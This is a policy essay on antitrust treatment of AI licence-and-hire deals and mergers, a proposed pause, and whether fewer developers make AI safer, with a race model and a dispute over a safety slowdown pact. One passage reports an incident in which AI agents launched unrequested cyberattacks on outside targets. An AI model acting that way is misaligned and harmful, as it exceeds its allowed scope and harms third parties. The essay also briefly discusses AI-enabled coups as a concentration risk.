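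A pause could use a simpler test. It might apply whenever a large AI or cloud company pays a startup or its owners more than a set amount and, within a year, hires the startup's founders or a large part of its technical staff. Requiring both a payment and hiring would exempt most ordinary business, because a company that hires an engineer does not usually pay the previous employer, and a company that licenses software does not usually hire the people who wrote it.

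The size of the payment is probably a better guide than the share of staff who move. A rule covering only deals in which more than half the staff moved would have included Inflection and Adept but missed Covariant. All the known payments in the table were well above the lowest threshold for an HSR filing.

The pause's wording would have to cover non-voting shares, convertible securities and payments under any name. Microsoft, for example, could easily have paid Inflection less for the licence and more for the promise not to sue. A fine set as a percentage of the deal's price would deter companies better than a daily fine. At 10%, the fine for Nvidia's deal with Groq would have been at least $1.7 billion.

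A company could still hire the staff without paying the startup. Fridman cites press reports of $250 million pay packages for individual AI researchers, so some companies could afford to pay staff enough to persuade them to leave. To prevent this, the government would have to bar engineers from taking certain jobs. Such a ban would severely restrict people who had done nothing wrong, and it would clash with California's policy of letting workers join a competitor.

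The pause could block licensing deals and the payments that come with them, while leaving engineers free to change employers. A startup that lost its engineers would then get no compensation until the pause ended. Startups close to running out of money would suffer most, because a deal to license their technology and hire their staff may be the best offer they receive. An exemption for failing companies would reduce this harm, although officials would have to decide quickly which ones were really failing.

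### Who loses compared with a sale

Everyone who owns shares has a claim on the price in an ordinary sale, but a venture capitalist quoted by Fridman said that in a licence-and-hire deal "the acquirer and the founder decide who comes along". The shares of those left behind often become worthless.

A hypothetical startup shows why. Its investors put in $300 million and own 40%. The employees the buyer wants to hire own another 40%, and the remaining staff own 20%. The investors can either take back their $300 million before the other owners are paid or take 40% of the proceeds. The buyer is willing to spend $1 billion, either to buy the whole company or to pay $500 million for a licence and $500 million to the people it hires.

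| Group | Sale | Licence-and-hire deal |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | $400 million | $300 million |
| Staff who move | $400 million | $633 million |
| Staff left behind | $200 million | $67 million |

The staff left behind lose two-thirds of their money even if the startup pays out everything it receives. If it keeps some of the cash to continue operating, they get less at first and hold shares in a company that has lost its best engineers.

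Investors' returns have varied widely. Fridman reports that Adept's backers only got their money back, while Accel, an early investor in Scale AI, expected about $2.5 billion. Startups may find it harder to recruit if new employees fear that the founders will leave without them. A pause that covered only acquisitions could therefore let large companies get most of what they wanted and leave ordinary employees worse off than after a sale.

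## Whether fewer independent developers would make AI safer

Some people would judge a pause mainly by its effect on the risk of catastrophe, such as a huge cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls. Merger law doesn't cover this risk, but even a small effect on it could outweigh everything else. The decision rule for a general pause used an invented figure of $5 billion for the harm from a bad deal. If a merger raised or lowered the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss would rise or fall by $10 billion. Nobody has measured how mergers affect this chance, and experts disagree even about whether they raise or lower it.

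### How a race could make developers careless

The argument for allowing consolidation is that competing developers skip safety work to stay ahead. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) also quotes a second researcher who left OpenAI that year and warned that even a careful developer feels pressure when others cut corners to catch up.

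*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this worry mathematically. Several developers race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 and 1. Caution slows a developer down, so the one with the highest capability minus caution wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites the paper in support of cooperation.

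A developer gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a competitor wins safely. The number e measures hostility, or how much developers mind losing to each other. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-best developer. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5. If the leader were fully cautious, the second developer could overtake it with caution just below 0.8. That would give the second developer almost an 80% chance of the full prize, which is better than a certain half. The leader therefore cuts its caution to 0.4. The second developer could now win only with caution below 0.2, which is worth no more to it than a 40% chance of half the prize, so it gives up. The leader wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster.

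Adding a competitor usually raises the risk of disaster because it tends to shrink the leader's lead. If developers' capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 2 and the hostility between them, e, is 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 23% with two developers, 32% with three and 39% with four. Reducing hostility can help as much as having fewer developers. If e is 0.25, the risk with four developers falls to 22%.

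However, a third competitor can slightly reduce the risk in the model if hostility is very low and each developer knows only its own capability. When capabilities range from 0 to 1 and hostility (e) is 0.1, the chance of disaster falls from 39.4% with two developers to 37.5% with three. The best of three developers is likely to be more capable than the best of two, so it can be more cautious.

The model does not include mergers, but it suggests that their effect depends on which developers merge. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1, and e is 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 40%. If the leader buys the second developer and becomes no more capable, its lead grows to 0.4 and the risk falls to 20%. If the second and third developers merge instead and reach 1.4 together, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 80%, even though this merger also leaves two developers.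 A partnership that gives a trailing developer more compute would also raise the risk in this model, although competition authorities usually welcome such deals.

These percentages come from invented inputs, so they are not forecasts. The model also includes only one race with one winner, and only the winner's mistakes matter. Real developers release new AI models every few months, can copy each other's safety methods, and may lose customers or face lawsuits after an accident. We can use the model to understand how a race could be dangerous, but not to estimate how dangerous the current one is.

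### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, commits it to leave such a race if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI would then "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It says the details would be settled case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

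OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with and start assisting a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, for example one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the race model, this would make AI safer if OpenAI were the closest competitor, because the leader would no longer have to hurry to stay ahead of it. But the assistance would probably consist of compute, staff or licensed technology, which a broad pause on partnerships would block. A 12-month pause could take up half of the two years.

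OpenAI could stop competing with another project without making an agreement. Assisting that project would require its consent, and Felstead thinks a court might then see an illegal agreement to restrict output. Felstead also notes that the Charter does not define which projects are safety-conscious or when one is close to success. OpenAI could therefore find reasons never to keep its promise to stop competing and assist, so a government should not give that promise much weight when designing a pause.

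### Why more developers might be safer

One argument for preventing consolidation is that a merger would put more power under one management. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that AI companies were themselves a source of risk, according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). They control large data centres, know best how to use their models, and may be able to influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

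Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a future in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, unlikely but very harmful. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson and colleagues, 2025) warns that a small group with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to seize power. Both arguments concern systems that may not exist yet. Still, a second developer with comparable models would make exclusive access harder to get.

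In September 2026, the European Union's antitrust chief similarly said that competition in AI reduces risk. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the official also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies, so this was not an argument for leaving safety to the market.

Separate companies can also check each other. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models, and such tests can find problems that a developer's own staff miss. After a merger, the same managers would control both the tests and the decision to publish the results. Competition also gives worried employees somewhere else to work. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Leike joined it after leaving OpenAI.

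With more developers, an accident is more likely, but it is less likely that every system fails at once. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance a year of releasing a model with a serious hidden flaw, and these chances are independent. Going from one developer to four raises the yearly chance of at least one flawed model from 5% to about 19%, but lowers the chance that every developer releases one from 5% to about 1 in 160,000. Fewer developers would therefore be safer if one flawed model is enough to cause a catastrophe, while more would be safer if the main danger is that everyone depends on the same flawed model.

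Developers' chances of making a safety mistake are unlikely to be independent, because they use similar methods. If four developers make the same mistakes, having all four protects the public little better than having one. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a group of OpenAI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. It also reports that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

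### A merger and a safety agreement

Developers could slow a race without merging by making a safety agreement on tests or on when to stop developing a model. They would remain separate companies with their own prices, staff and products. A merger permanently ends all competition between two companies, including competition that doesn't increase risk.

US law treats an agreement between companies to slow research more harshly than a merger in one respect. The government reviews a large merger before it closes, but the merged company may then slow its own research as it likes. If two separate companies agree to slow theirs, section 1 of the Sherman Act applies, because it forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they normally condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for it. *Can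 Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could treat an agreement to halt AI development the same way.

The legal risk of a halt depends on how it is arranged. The risk is lowest when a developer stops on its own, because it has made no agreement, and highest when several developers make a binding promise to stop. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would test the models and order a halt when one failed. Verification and penalties make a joint halt more likely to hold, but they also make it easier to prove that an agreement exists.

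A good reason for the agreement might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that bidding on price would endanger public safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but it could take companies years of litigation to find out.

### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

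In his September essay, Amodei argued that developers should slow their progress so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that every frontier company have independent evaluators inside it, that companies in democratic countries share common standards and limits on their rate of progress, and that talks with authoritarian governments follow. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), he wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations.

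Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would not wait for an exemption. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Lehane did not expect to need a waiver and pointed out that airlines may share sensitive safety information (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

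On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of their products. They argue that a slowdown makes paid subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want an injunction and triple damages. They rely on public statements and do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

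The complaint's weak point is that Lehane confirmed only cooperation on safety, not an agreement to slow down. But the possible damages could deter even lawful cooperation. In a hypothetical case where 20 million subscribers each paid $20 a month for a service that a slowdown had made worth 10% less, their loss over a year would be $480 million, and tripled damages would be $1.44 billion.

Members of Congress had begun work on an antitrust exemption before the essay appeared. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July to protect some safety cooperation, and Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to attach an exemption to defence legislation. FTC chairman Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption, according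 to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026).

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360 describes the companies' proposed exemption as broad, whereas Amodei had called for a narrow one.

Several critics outside government agreed. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse but proposes its own structure for safety talks. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that the commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. It also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

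An August post from Anthropic's side, archived by The Code, responds to the charge that such proposals protect the leaders. It says Anthropic's preferred plan would slow only the very best models and let companies that are catching up continue. This is a good answer on competition, but the plan creates a safety problem. In the race model, a smaller lead makes the leader less cautious, and Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could let the least careful developers catch up. A plan that satisfied Ferguson might therefore do less for safety.

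### Whether a pause would stop joint safety testing

A pause on deals could accidentally block safety cooperation if its wording covered every "partnership" between AI companies. The legal risks in the table draw on Felstead, and the last column is a judgement about how officials might word a broad pause.

| Arrangement | Risk under the Sherman Act | Would a broad pause cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's released models | Lower; OpenAI and Anthropic have done it | Only if it covers cooperation without shares or payment |
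| Testing unreleased models | Less certain, since companies may learn competitors' plans | Same |
| Sharing compute for safety tests | Depends on the terms | Probably, if it covers compute contracts |
| Helping a competitor and ceasing to compete | High | Yes, if compute, staff or technology changes hands |
| Jointly stopping development | Highest | Probably not, since nobody acquires anything |

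An exception could allow developers to test models together, report accidents and share information about security weaknesses, provided that nobody received equity, exclusive rights or payment above the cost of the work. It should forbid them to exchange prices, customer lists or launch dates. The companies could give the government a copy of the agreement when they signed it and let smaller developers join on the same terms. Any compute they shared could be limited to safety tests. Help like that promised in OpenAI's Charter should need separate approval, because it would end competition between two developers.

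Such an exception would not protect the companies from an antitrust lawsuit. To protect them, Felstead suggests extending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss. The act does not cover agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to add a narrow, temporary exception for safety. Congress could also write an exemption like the one it passed in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats.

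The agencies could act sooner by issuing new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They withdrew the old ones in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Neither step would bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

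If Congress required developers to stop at a certain level of danger, they could comply without agreeing among themselves, which would remove most of the antitrust problem. Elected officials would also decide when to slow down, which answers part of Karpf's objection.

### Observations that would help settle the question

The independent evaluators Amodei wants could test the race model's main prediction by recording how long each developer tests a model and which checks it drops, then seeing whether testing gets shorter when a competitor comes close. They would have to allow for better tools, which can also shorten testing. If a developer's lead did not affect how long it tested, the safety argument for consolidation would be much weaker.

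Researchers could measure how far developers share errors by running the same safety tests on every frontier model. If two models each failed 10% of the tests and their failures were independent, the failures would overlap on about 1% of the tests. If they overlapped on 8%, having two developers would provide little extra protection.

The danger from concentrated power is harder to test before it is too late. Governments could at least track how much of their own work depends on one developer's models, and regularly try moving some of it to a competitor's.
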